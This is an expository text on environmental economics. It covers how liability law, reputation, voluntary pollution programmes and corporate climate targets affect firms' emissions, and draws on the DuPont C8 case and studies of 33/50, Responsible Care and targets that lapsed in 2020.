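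Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, tested whether shielding parent companies from their subsidiaries' liabilities affects pollution. Under Superfund, a US law, companies can be liable for cleaning up toxic sites long after the sites close. Cleaning up a site on the government's priority list costs $43 million on average, and some clean-ups cost far more. Before 1998, federal appeals courts in some regions held parents liable for an insolvent subsidiary's clean-up if they controlled the subsidiary or had the power to. Courts in other regions held them liable only if they had abused the corporate form, such as by using the subsidiary for fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and ruled that a parent is liable only if it abused the corporate form or ran the polluting plant itself.

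The ruling gave new protection to parent companies in the first group of regions and changed little in the second. Akey and Appel compared the chemicals that subsidiaries' plants in the two groups released into the ground from 1994 to 2003. In their main estimates, they compared plants with the same parent and allowed for changes in the use of each chemical.

Plants whose parent companies had gained protection increased their toxic ground emissions by 5% to 9% relative to the others. The increase was about 17% for plants whose parents were listed on the stock market. Pollution-reducing changes to equipment and production processes became 15% to 17% less common, but output and employment did not change noticeably, so the plants were making about the same amount with less pollution control. The increase in emissions included chemicals known to harm people and was concentrated in subsidiaries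 that were less able to pay their debts, where a parent's liability matters most.

Plants without a parent company showed no increase, so a regional boom or a change in local attitudes is unlikely to explain the result. But the figures do not measure how much plants would pollute without any liability, because the subsidiaries remained liable and a separate law still regulated waste at working plants.

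Conversely, some evidence suggests that firms pollute less when liability is harder to escape. A 2008 court decision involving the company Apex Oil made it harder to shed certain clean-up duties in bankruptcy, which left creditors to bear more of the cost. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) reports that companies close to bankruptcy then released less of the chemicals concerned. This evidence is weaker because the decision came just before the worst of the 2008–09 recession. Laura Starks, who discussed the paper at a conference, raised this problem and asked whether the estimated reductions were too large.

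### DuPont and C8

DuPont could afford to pay for a great deal of harm. But even a rich company may not expect to pay if its victims are unlikely to find out what it did, or if they will take decades to do so. Its expected bill is then closer to

*p × q × d × min(A, H)*

where *q* is the chance that the victims will win and *d* is the value today of a dollar paid when they do.

DuPont used the chemical PFOA, also known as C8, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026; first circulated in 2017) reconstructs the company's choices from internal documents that came out in lawsuits. By the end of the 1970s, the company knew that C8 was toxic, did not break down and built up in the body. In 1984, it secretly tested tap water near the plant and found C8 in it.

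DuPont executives met that May to consider whether to stop using C8, burn the waste in an incinerator, or carry on as before. Stopping would have put $100 million to $200 million of annual profit at risk. The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. They carried on as before, and the company later more than doubled its production of C8.

Shapira and Zingales estimate that the incinerator would have cost $18.8 million, with future spending discounted to 1984. They estimate the harm to health at $369 million, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people with the most contaminated water and excluding all environmental damage. The incinerator would have been worth building even if it had prevented only about 5% of that harm.

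Whether building one would have paid DuPont's shareholders depends on what the company could expect to pay if it did not. The known legal costs up to 2017 came to more than $1.1 billion, but most fell due long after the decision. Shapira and Zingales discounted them to 1984 at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on short-term government debt that year. Roughly $470 million of settlements, medical monitoring and penalties from 2005 was worth about $66 million in 1984, and the $670 million settlement of 2017 was worth about $31 million. All the payments together were worth around $100 million.

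If the executives had foreseen every payment, the incinerator would have been more profitable than polluting only if they thought the chance of having to pay was above 19% ($18.8 million divided by $100 million).

Discounting reduces the effect of later settlements on this result. Another $1 billion paid in 2025 would have been worth about $22 million in 1984, and would lower the break-even chance from 19% to about 15%. If the extra payment were $5 billion instead, the chance would fall to about 9%. Shapira and Zingales also expect DuPont's spin-off of the business that used C8 to reduce the effect of any further costs on its shareholders.

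Nobody knows what chance of being caught the executives had in mind. Shapira and Zingales argue that it was below 19%, because the victims' success depended on several lucky events. A family of farmers whose cattle were dying found a lawyer, Robert Bilott, who usually defended chemical companies and knew what to look for in their files. DuPont's lawyers had written frank emails without realising that a court could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. And the victims' lawyers spent $70 million of the settlement on a health study of about 65,000 people, which led to proof that C8 was linked to disease. If these four events were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance of all four would be about 6%.

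That calculation is only an illustration, because the victims might have won something by another route, and almost any sequence of events looks unlikely in hindsight. Better evidence that companies in general were hiding risks comes from 1991, when EPA offered reduced penalties for reporting chemical hazards late. Companies sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years.

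The documents don't prove that the executives set out to profit from making people ill. A memo on the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that low exposure to C8 was not a health hazard, although the memo left out important findings. The case shows that severe pollution can be profitable even for a solvent and respected company, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

DuPont also made the delay longer. When company scientists asked in 1991 for money to study the effects of C8, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". Executives who received a 1994 memo on C8 had to return their numbered copies for shredding. Shapira and Zingales propose changing the rules on the interest that courts add to damages. If a company had to pay interest from the date of the harm, at a rate as high as its own return on the money, it would gain nothing by delaying payment.

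### Whether polluters lose business

A company that pollutes may lose customers, find it harder to recruit, or pay more to borrow. Wehrly separates these reputational costs from fines and clean-up costs, and points out that legal penalties have to provide more of the deterrence if reputational costs are small.

Economists usually measure legal costs and lost business with an event study. When news of a violation breaks, they compare the change in the company's share price with the change they would have expected from the movement of the rest of the market. For example, if a company worth $10 billion loses 1% more of its value than expected, its shareholders have lost $100 million. If the company later pays $90 million in fines, damages and clean-up costs, at most $10 million of that loss can be attributed to lost business.

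Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost a significant amount of market value. The losses were about as large as the legal penalties, which leaves almost nothing to attribute to reputation. The study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and used share prices over two days, according to the summary in Mirova's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*. The fines were known in 148 cases.

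Investors must guess the legal penalty when the news breaks, and they can guess badly. In *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (1999), an earlier version of the research, Lott, Karpoff and Rankine could explain very little of why some companies paid more than others. The average over many cases is therefore more reliable than the figure for any one company. It also does not cover violations that nobody discovered or pollution that was legal.

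One likely reason for the result is that a polluter's customers are usually not its victims. Teflon pans worked as expected for the people who bought them, but C8, a chemical used to make Teflon, contaminated the drinking water of people who lived near a factory in West Virginia. A company that sells contaminated food has more to fear, because its own customers fall ill and can easily buy something else.

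Shapira and Zingales conclude that reputation deters harms that are immediate, concentrated and certain, and fails when harms are delayed, spread out and uncertain. When the press reported on C8, the managers responsible in the 1980s had died or retired, or were not mentioned. Yet little besides reputation holds companies to some of their promises. For example, a company that misses a climate target it set for itself may face no legal penalty.

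### Where liability does work

Liability can still work well when there are few victims, they can trace the harm to its source, and the firm can pay the damages.

Suppose a factory with $100 million in assets has a 10% chance each year of a leak that would do $2 million of damage to the fish farm next door. A better valve would cost $50,000 a year and halve the chance of a leak, saving the fish farm an average of $100,000 a year. The fish farmer knows what the factory stores and would notice the dead fish at once. If the farmer had a 90% chance of winning damages and received them after two years, the valve would still save the factory an average of about $82,000 a year, discounted at 5%, so the factory would install it. The two owners might also agree on the valve without involving a lawyer.

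The evidence from *Bestfoods* supports this view as well as the case against limited liability. Companies cut back on pollution control when their parent companies gained protection, so the threat of liability must have affected them before. Akey and Appel also cite earlier research that found fewer environmental accidents under strict liability.

Having many victims hinders a lawsuit less than it hinders a bargain. A class action lets one set of lawyers sue on behalf of everyone affected, as they did for the 70,000 people with C8 in their water. But someone has to discover the cause first, and the company must still have money when they do. Lyondell Chemical filed for bankruptcy when it faced Superfund claims of $4.8 billion, and the EPA recovered only a fraction of that. Even when the cause is known, as with carbon dioxide, a household that loses its home to a flood can hardly show which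 of the world's millions of emitters should pay.

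## Testing whether a voluntary programme cut pollution

Firms sometimes promise to pollute less when no court or law requires it. Many do so by joining a voluntary programme, in which a government agency or trade association sets out what members should do. By 2008 the United States had more than 200 such regional and national programmes, according to Environmental Protection's *Study: Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations* (2008).

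A programme's organisers usually report how far members' emissions have fallen. The programme's effect is the difference between members' actual emissions and what the same firms would have emitted without it (the counterfactual). Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so evaluators have to estimate it. Estimates by the organisers themselves should be treated with particular caution. A chapter from the National Academies Press compares trade associations that assess their own programmes to students who write and grade their own exams.

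### How self-selection misleads

Suppose the plants that join a programme had already begun replacing their old boilers, while most other plants had not. The figures below are invented and show average emissions per plant in tonnes a year.

| Plants | Two years before the start | At the start | Two years after the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined | 120 | 100 | 80 |
| Did not join | 100 | 95 | 90 |

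The programme had no effect. Emissions from the firms that joined fell by 20 tonnes in the two years before it began and by another 20 in the two years after, because the firms were replacing old boilers. But the organisers could truthfully report that members had cut emissions by 20% since the programme began, or by 33% if they measured from two years earlier.

Firms choose whether to join a voluntary programme, and those that join may differ from the rest in ways that would affect their emissions even without it. This problem is called self-selection.

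Self-selection can also hide a programme's success. Suppose the plants that joined were expanding, and the programme kept their emissions at 100 tonnes instead of 110. They would still look worse than the other plants, whose emissions fell by 5 tonnes.

### Finding a fair comparison

The most common method is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among other firms from the change among joiners. In the table, this gives

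(80 − 100) − (90 − 95) = −15

The subtraction removes any fixed difference between the groups and anything that affects both equally, such as a recession. Evaluators often make the same calculation with a regression:

*emissions = α + β₁J + β₂P + β₃(J × P)*

*J* is 1 for plants that joined and 0 for the rest, and *P* is 1 after the programme starts and 0 before. Here *α* is 95, *β₁* is 5, *β₂* is −5 and *β₃*, the estimated effect of the programme, is −15.

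The true effect was zero. Difference-in-differences assumes that the two groups' emissions would have changed by the same amount without the programme, which is false here. There was a sign of this before the programme began, when the joiners' emissions were already falling by 15 tonnes more than the others'.

A better comparison group would be plants that had also ordered new boilers but did not join. Evaluators look for such plants by matching. They estimate each plant's chance of joining from its size, age, industry and other characteristics, and compare joiners with non-joiners that had a similar chance. This works only for characteristics in the data, so matching might not help if nobody recorded the boiler orders.

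An instrument can deal with differences that nobody recorded. It is something that changes a firm's chance of joining but does not affect its pollution in any other way. Suppose an agency picks 100 of 200 similar plants by lottery and sends them invitations. Sixty of the invited plants join, and so do 20 of the others. Two years later, the invited plants emit 86 tonnes on average and the others 90. The effect of joining is then

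*difference in emissions ÷ difference in the share that joined = −4 ÷ 0.4 = −10 tonnes*

This is the effect on plants that joined because of the invitation. Plants that would have joined anyway may have responded differently.

Invitations may affect pollution directly. In 2007 Ohio's environmental agency invited 100 of the state's largest emitters of toxic chemicals to join its Tox-Minus Initiative, and 44 joined. Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, found that invited plants cut their toxic air emissions significantly whether or not they joined. Using the invitation as an instrument for membership would therefore have wrongly attributed the effect of being invited to membership. Some of the fall may also have been unrelated to the invitation, since plants chosen for high emissions in one year tend to emit less later.

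### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the EPA asked companies to help cut national releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined. They received publicity and certificates, did not have to set a numerical target, and could drop out without penalty. The EPA announced that the country had reached the 50% goal a year early.

The 1988 baseline let companies count cuts they had made before the programme existed. An international treaty to protect the ozone layer was also forcing companies to phase out two of the 17 chemicals.

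Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical companies from 1991 to 1993 and found that joining the programme significantly reduced toxic releases, even after allowing for self-selection. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, studied companies from 19 industry groups using data up to 1995, and instead attributed the fall in emissions to a trend independent of the programme.

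Later researchers had records of which plants had made commitments, but their findings still conflicted. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, examined 2,034 plants owned by 197 companies in the programme. Plants that made their own commitment cut emissions no more than the others. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that participating plants did cut their releases faster from 1988 to 1995.

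The choice of comparison plants may explain part of the disagreement. In an earlier version of their research, Bi and Khanna also included plants whose parent companies had not joined. With that comparison, a difference between companies can look like an effect of the programme. But if a company that joined made cuts at all its plants, comparing those plants with one another would not show the effect. The evidence is therefore consistent with some benefit, though much less than the headline figure of 50%.

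### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. The share of Americans who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association created Responsible Care and required all its members to take part. The programme's codes covered more than 100 management practices but set no targets for reducing emissions. Firms assessed their own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled no firms for failing to meet the codes.

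In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) used data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Programme members started out dirtier than other firms and improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But that test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect.

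The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members makes the programme look worse than it was.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used instruments to correct for self-selection in data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. One set of instruments was based on a firm's other plants. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for Dow as a whole, but the pressure does not directly reduce pollution at its plant in Louisiana. This assumes that Dow does not apply what it learns in New Jersey to its Louisiana plant.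 Another instrument was whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and measured air pollution per employee. The average effect in that draft was not statistically significant and could have been anything from a 2% cut to a 12% increase. The size of any increase is uncertain, but neither version found that members cut pollution more than other firms.

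Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. Using instrumental variables, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction. Their matching estimate was much smaller, at 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The programme may have done better on accidents because an explosion injures the firm's own workers and wrecks its own equipment, while routine emissions mostly harm other people.

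### Climate Challenge

The US Department of Energy and the electricity industry set up Climate Challenge when the Clinton administration was considering a system of tradable permits for greenhouse gases. Utilities signed 124 agreements, each with its own commitments for 2000, and could leave at any time without penalty.

In *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009) studied 132 utilities that produced 61% of the electricity generated by US utilities. They estimated each utility's chance of joining the programme from factors such as political pressure in its state, membership of the trade association and past spending on pollution control. They then tested whether utilities with a higher chance of joining emitted less carbon dioxide per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000.

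Overall, participants cut their emissions no more than non-participants. Utilities that signed at the opening ceremony in March 1995 cut theirs more, but those that joined later did not. The early group had faced more political pressure and had spent more on pollution control before the programme began. Their better record may therefore be partly due to self-selection, despite the correction for it.

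### ISO 14001

ISO 14001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its effects on the environment. To be certified, a plant has to set its own goals, adopt procedures for meeting them and pass an outside audit. The standard does not limit the plant's emissions, so a heavy polluter can be certified.

In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash examined more than 3,000 plants regulated under the US Clean Air Act. Certified plants cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after accounting for past emissions, compliance records and self-selection. This is a better result than most studies of Responsible Care or Climate Challenge found, but a regulator was already monitoring these plants.

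### Why firms join

A firm may join a voluntary programme to learn about savings it has overlooked, attract customers who care about the environment, prevent a new law or prepare for one. These motives matter for an evaluation because they suggest what the firm would have done if it had not joined.

A company in a voluntary programme can appeal to customers with less effort if they cannot tell which members have cut pollution. King and Lenox found that well-known companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, and so were companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business. Membership could give a dirty company some of the reputation of cleaner members. Staying out can also embarrass a company. In 1995 a campaign group listed the utility Virginia Power among the worst polluters, partly because it had not joined Climate Challenge.

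Legal risk also affected who joined 33/50. According to Innes and Sam (2008), earlier researchers had found that potential liability and green marketing were among the motives for joining. Plants that had faced more inspections or penalties under the Clean Air Act were more likely to take part, although EPA had said it would not single out companies for scrutiny if they stayed out.

The wish to prevent regulation was explicit in Climate Challenge. The head of the utilities' trade association said the industry would keep up its voluntary efforts "while opposing government and international mandates". The Department of Energy said an effective voluntary effort might make legislation unnecessary. It also suggested that companies might get credit for early cuts if a law came later, which gave cleaner utilities a reason to put their cuts on record.

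When a programme prevents or delays a law, comparing members with non-members leaves out its largest harm. Suppose a programme cuts an industry's emissions by 5%, but the government would otherwise have passed a tax that cut them by 15%. Members would look better than non-members, yet emissions would be higher than without the programme.

In 1998, European carmakers voluntarily agreed to reduce average emissions from new cars to 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. The average that year was still about 154 grams, and the European Union adopted binding limits in 2009. Milor (2025), in *Beyond Voluntary*, notes that many observers saw the agreement as evidence of multinational companies' influence over European decisions. How much the agreement harmed the climate depends on whether governments would have acted sooner without it.

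### Whether abatement pays for itself

Advocates of voluntary programmes often argue that cutting pollution saves money. In the example of the factory and the town, the factory would save money by removing the first tonne of soot. It would then need information about the saving, rather than a tax, to make that cut.

The claim is most plausible for energy, because burning less fuel lowers a firm's fuel bill. Suppose insulating a furnace costs $100,000 and saves $40,000 a year. The work pays for itself in two and a half years, a better return than most investments offer.

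Yet firms reject many such projects. Soren Anderson and Richard Newell (2004), in *Information Programs for Technology Adoption*, studied manufacturing plants that had received energy audits from a US government programme. The plants carried out only about half of the recommended projects. Their choices implied that they required a return of 50% to 100% a year, so they would probably have rejected the furnace insulation.

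These plants may have been neglecting good investments. But an audit can overstate savings or miss costs, such as managers' time or lost production during the work. Meredith Fowlie, Michael Greenstone and Catherine Wolfram (2018), in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, compared predicted and actual savings in an experiment with about 30,000 households in Michigan. Engineers' models had predicted more than three times the energy savings that the households achieved, and the improvements cost about twice what they saved. Factories may be different, but the experiment shows that estimates of unused savings need checking against later bills.

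Results from energy programmes also suggest that easy savings exist but are limited. *Resources* magazine (2007), summarising case studies edited by Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer, reported that energy and climate programmes cut participants' emissions by less than 10%, and typically by about 5%. Participants in one US programme, Climate Wise, lost their advantage over other firms after a year or two. They may simply have made the same improvements slightly earlier.

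Toxic waste is a harder case, because destroying it usually saves no fuel. DuPont's incinerator for C8 would have been a pure cost unless it prevented lawsuits or fines. Khanna and Damon found that joining 33/50 lowered chemical companies' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profitability. They argued that public recognition and the chance to avoid liability and compliance costs gave companies strong reasons to join. If that explains the expected profits, much of the return came from the law and public pressure, and that return would shrink if governments relied on voluntary action alone.

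### Audits, sanctions and the threat of law

Andrew King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes discipline their members through campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and assess compliance impartially, often through outside auditors.

An audit alone may do little to cut pollution. Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory from 2005. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change, 821 plants in all from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. An auditor can only check what a programme requires, and a firm can follow management procedures without polluting less. Nicole Darnall, who pooled nine earlier studies with Stephen Sides, also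 linked programmes' disappointing results to weak goals.

American nuclear power companies had stronger reasons to comply with their industry's programme. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, inspected plants and could report persistent offenders to the government regulator. By the time King and Lenox wrote, it had twice shared its assessments with the regulator, and one plant had to shut down as a result. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. But its effect is harder to separate from the regulator's, because every company running a nuclear plant was a member and there were no non-members for comparison.

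From 1996, energy-intensive firms in Denmark could get back nearly all of a new carbon tax if they agreed to have an energy audit and make every improvement that would pay for itself quickly enough. A firm that broke the agreement had to repay the whole rebate. Studies found cuts of 2% to 8%, though the higher figure came from a small sample.

Members of programmes with strong incentives cut their emissions only slightly more than members of programmes with weaker ones. The main benefit of strong incentives was that more firms joined. If members cut their emissions by 5%, a programme that covers 20% of an industry's emissions reduces the total by 1%, while one that covers 90% reduces it by 4.5%.

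The threat of a law can also change the behaviour of firms outside a programme. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs*, Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton studied a programme for metal-finishing firms, partly because those firms faced a credible threat of regulation. Members cut pollution no more than other firms at first, but they made more progress in later years. The threat helped explain the cuts in both groups. Comparing members with non-members would therefore miss part of the threat's effect. If a government withdrew the threat because the programme seemed to be working, emissions could rise in both groups.

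## Judging a company's climate target

A company can also set a voluntary target for cutting its emissions without joining a programme. It then chooses which emissions to count, which year to measure from and what to say at the end. By 2025, 84% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of the largest American companies, had disclosed a climate target, according to Tonello's *Emission Impossible*.

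Suppose that in 2022 a company promised to cut its emissions to half their 2019 level by 2030. The figures below are invented and are in thousands of tonnes a year.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own emissions | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Emissions from generating its electricity | 40 | 30 | 45 |
| Deduction for renewable-energy certificates | 0 | 0 | −30 |
| **Emissions that count towards the target** | 60 | 45 | 30 |
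| Emissions of suppliers and customers | 140 | 150 | 200 |
| **All emissions, before certificates** | 200 | 195 | 260 |

In 2030 the company can truthfully announce that it has met its target, although its total emissions have risen by 30%.

### Which emissions count

Companies divide their emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 is what their own furnaces and vehicles emit. Scope 2 comes from generating the electricity, steam, heating and cooling they buy. Scope 3 is everything else, from suppliers' factories to customers' use of the product. The company in the table set a target that excludes scope 3, which made up 70% of its emissions in 2019.

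Tonello reports that 82% of S&P 500 companies disclose scope 3 emissions, which include those from suppliers and from customers' use of a company's products, but only 33% have an explicit target for reducing them. Companies have less control over their suppliers' emissions than over their own, and often have to estimate them from averages. But if an oil company's target excludes scope 3, it doesn't cover emissions from the fuel its customers burn.

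A company's emissions can also fall in one scope while rising in another. ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”* reports that Google's scope 3 emissions, about 80% of its total, grew by 25% in 2025 while its operational emissions fell.

### The starting year and the unit

In the example, half of the reported cut happened before the company announced its target. The 33/50 programme's 1988 baseline had the same flaw. *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape* (Aldy, Toffel and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a large percentage cut from a high baseline could please both people who care about the climate, who notice the percentage, and people who worry about costs, who notice the baseline.

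Even an honest baseline can go out of date. A company that sells a dirty factory should also subtract that factory's emissions from the base year, or the sale will look like a cut in emissions. The NewClimate Institute points out that scope 3 figures are especially hard to compare over time, because companies' business models and market shares change. Tonello gives the example of eBay, whose scope 3 trend changed because of new assumptions about transport emissions.

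An absolute target limits total emissions, while an intensity target limits emissions per unit of output or revenue. If the company in the table doubled its output between 2019 and 2030, its emissions per unit fell by 35% even as its total emissions rose. An intensity target can make sense for an efficient steelmaker that is taking business from dirtier rivals, but it does not limit the company's total emissions. Aldy and colleagues found that intensity targets made up roughly half of American companies' emissions targets in 2010 and less than a quarter by 2024.

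A company can switch between intensity and absolute targets. The electricity company Xcel Energy promised to cut its emissions intensity by 7% from its 2003 level by 2012, but by Aldy and colleagues' calculations it missed that target. In 2015 it promised to cut its absolute emissions by 23% from their 2005 level by 2017, and missed that target too. In 2018 it promised a cut of 80% by 2030.

### Certificates and offsets

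A renewable-energy certificate records that a generator produced a certain amount of renewable electricity. A company that buys one can report that much of its own electricity as clean, even if its local power stations burn coal. Companies therefore report scope 2 emissions in two ways. The location-based figure uses the average emissions of the local grid, and the market-based figure reflects certificates and contracts.

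From 2021 to 2025, the median S&P 500 company's scope 2 emissions fell by about 39% on the location-based measure and about 59% on the market-based one. Tonello notes that NVIDIA and T-Mobile reported zero market-based emissions in 2025 despite substantial location-based ones. In the example, the company's own emissions and those from its electricity totalled 60,000 tonnes in both 2019 and 2030, so the certificates account for the entire reported cut.

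A renewable energy certificate reduces pollution only if buying it leads to more renewable power. If the wind farm would have kept running anyway, the buyer has paid only for the right to claim its power. A long contract that helps a developer finance a new wind farm is more likely to make a difference. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which writes the most widely used emissions accounting rules, has proposed requiring stronger evidence that clean electricity matches a company's consumption by time and place. Google began using certificates that match its consumption hour by hour in 2025, according to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*.

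An offset is a credit for cutting or removing emissions somewhere else, for example by protecting a forest. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Benedict Probst and colleagues, 2024) pooled studies of projects that had issued about a fifth of all credits to date, and estimated that less than 16% of those credits represented real cuts. At that rate, a company that bought credits for 30,000 tonnes would have prevented less than 5,000. The share varied widely by type of project, and was much higher for destroying one industrial gas than for efficient cooking stoves.

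A target's wording gives some clue to how much it relies on offsets. A company that promises net zero is supposed to cut its own emissions as far as it can and remove the rest from the air, while one that promises to be carbon neutral can use a wider range of offsets. Aldy and colleagues warn that the two may differ little in practice. A target is easier to check if it states the company's own cut as a separate number.

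### What happened to targets that ended in 2020

*Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, by Lu, Kim and Jiang, examines what happened to 1,041 firms' targets that ended in 2020. Most of the firms (633) reported that they had met their targets, 88 had failed, and the researchers could find no result for the other 320. In the published version, which Lu (2025) summarises, 9% of firms failed and 31% had no result that could be found.

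The airline Finnair was among the firms whose targets disappeared. When 2020 came, its financial statements did not mention the old target, and it had set new ones for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

Many of the missing results were probably failures. Trellis' *The consequences of missing emissions targets?* reports Lu's estimate, based on firms' emissions data, that almost two-thirds of the firms whose absolute targets disappeared had missed them. If the same were true of all 320 firms with missing results, about 300 firms would have missed their targets, or 29% of the sample instead of 9%. Targets were also unusually easy to meet in 2020 because the pandemic grounded flights and closed factories.

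Firms that missed their climate targets rarely drew attention to it. Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that did so. Of those reports, 26 acknowledged that the target was incomplete, and only 16 used a word such as "missing" or "fail". None of the 88 firms issued a press release about the failure. The press covered only three of the failures, all of which the firms had already admitted, and none of the targets that disappeared.

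Lu and colleagues also found no significant change in share prices or trading when the results came out, and no significant increase in shareholder proposals. Media sentiment and environmental ratings did not worsen significantly. The share-price test covered only about 90 firms and could have missed a small effect, but there was little sign of a penalty that would worry a manager.

Announcing a target, by contrast, brought wide press coverage and better environmental ratings. The few firms that admitted missing their targets may have fared worse than those that kept quiet. After headlines about missed targets named FedEx and Kraft Heinz, both companies' shares fell relative to the market. Two cases are weak evidence, but a company that expects to miss its target has an obvious reason to stop mentioning it.

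Outside approval of a target does not show that the company is on track to meet it. The Science Based Targets initiative, the main body that validates companies' targets, checks whether a proposed target is consistent with international climate goals. The NewClimate Institute complains that this system rewards companies more for setting ambitious targets than for acting on them. Auditors checked the scope 1 and 2 emissions figures of about 70% of S&P 500 companies in 2024, but an auditor can approve the figures of a company that is far behind its target.

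### Separating a target from government policy

A company that meets its target may only have obeyed the law. Suppose that a firm would emit 100 units if it did nothing, and that each unit it cuts costs $2 more than the last. Cutting *q* units then has a marginal abatement cost of $2*q*. The firm sets a target because each unit it cuts is worth $40 to it in goodwill from customers, staff and investors. It cuts until

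*2q = 40*

which gives 20 units. Now suppose the government charges $50 for each unit emitted. The firm cuts 25 units whether or not it has a target.

Aldy and colleagues assume that such a firm acts on the higher of the two figures. The target then adds nothing, though the firm can still report beating it by five units. This assumption is reasonable if the $40 was a guess about future carbon prices, or if the firm loses interest once it reaches its target. Some companies do base their internal carbon prices on the public ones they face. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries, for example, uses $48.40 a tonne, based on Singapore's carbon tax.

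The two figures can be added together if customers will pay for every unit the firm cuts, including those it would have cut anyway because of the carbon price. Each unit cut is then worth $90 to the firm, so it cuts 45 units instead of 25. But if the carbon price comes from a cap with tradable permits, the extra 20 units may only free permits for another firm to use.

Other policies change the result again.

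| Policy | Cut without the $40 benefit | Cut with it | Added by the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| $50 carbon price, firm acts on the higher figure | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| $50 carbon price, the two add up | 25 | 45 | 20 |
| Rule that forces a cut of 20 units | 20 | 36 | 16 |
| Subsidy that pays half the cost | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The fourth row uses Aldy and colleagues' assumption that the rule requires particular cuts without regard to their cost. The rule uses up some of the cheap cuts, so each further unit costs $2.50 more than the last instead of $2 more. In the last row, the subsidy alone produces no cut because the firm would still pay half the cost for no return. With the $40 benefit, the subsidy doubles the cut.

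A careless comparison of two firms can therefore find no effect even when a carbon price and a target both led to cuts. Suppose one firm faces a carbon price of $40 and has no target, while an identical firm elsewhere has the $40 benefit from a target and faces no carbon price. Both cut 20 units. Someone who knew about only the carbon price or only the target would conclude that it had failed.

Aldy and colleagues made a first attempt to measure the effect of targets on emissions, using 257 American plants in heavy industries such as steel, cement and oil refining from 2011 to 2023. After a parent company adopted a target, a plant's emissions were 0.2% lower than expected from the trend at other companies' plants, with a margin of error from a fall of about 7% to a rise of about 7%. The estimate can't show that targets are useless, because the plants belonged to only 35 firms, and firms choose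 whether to adopt targets, which could bias the comparison. But it doesn't support the large percentages in companies' announcements.

### What the usual data leave out

Most research on targets relies on data from CDP, a non-profit (formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project) that surveys companies about their emissions. CDP does not survey every company, and those it surveys can refuse to answer or ask it not to publish their answers.

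Aldy and colleagues built a database from companies' own reports. It covers 2,986 companies in the Russell 3000, an index that includes almost the whole American stock market by value, and records any targets they announced from 2000 to 2024. About 1,000 of the companies had adopted targets for reducing emissions, and 676 had promised to reach net zero. Nearly 80% of electricity companies had a target, compared with 19% of manufacturers.

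In 2023, 58% of the companies with known targets appeared only in the new database, 39% appeared in both and 3% only in CDP's. Lu and colleagues drew their sample from CDP, so their results may not apply to companies that never answer its survey. Those companies could be less open about failure, or just smaller.

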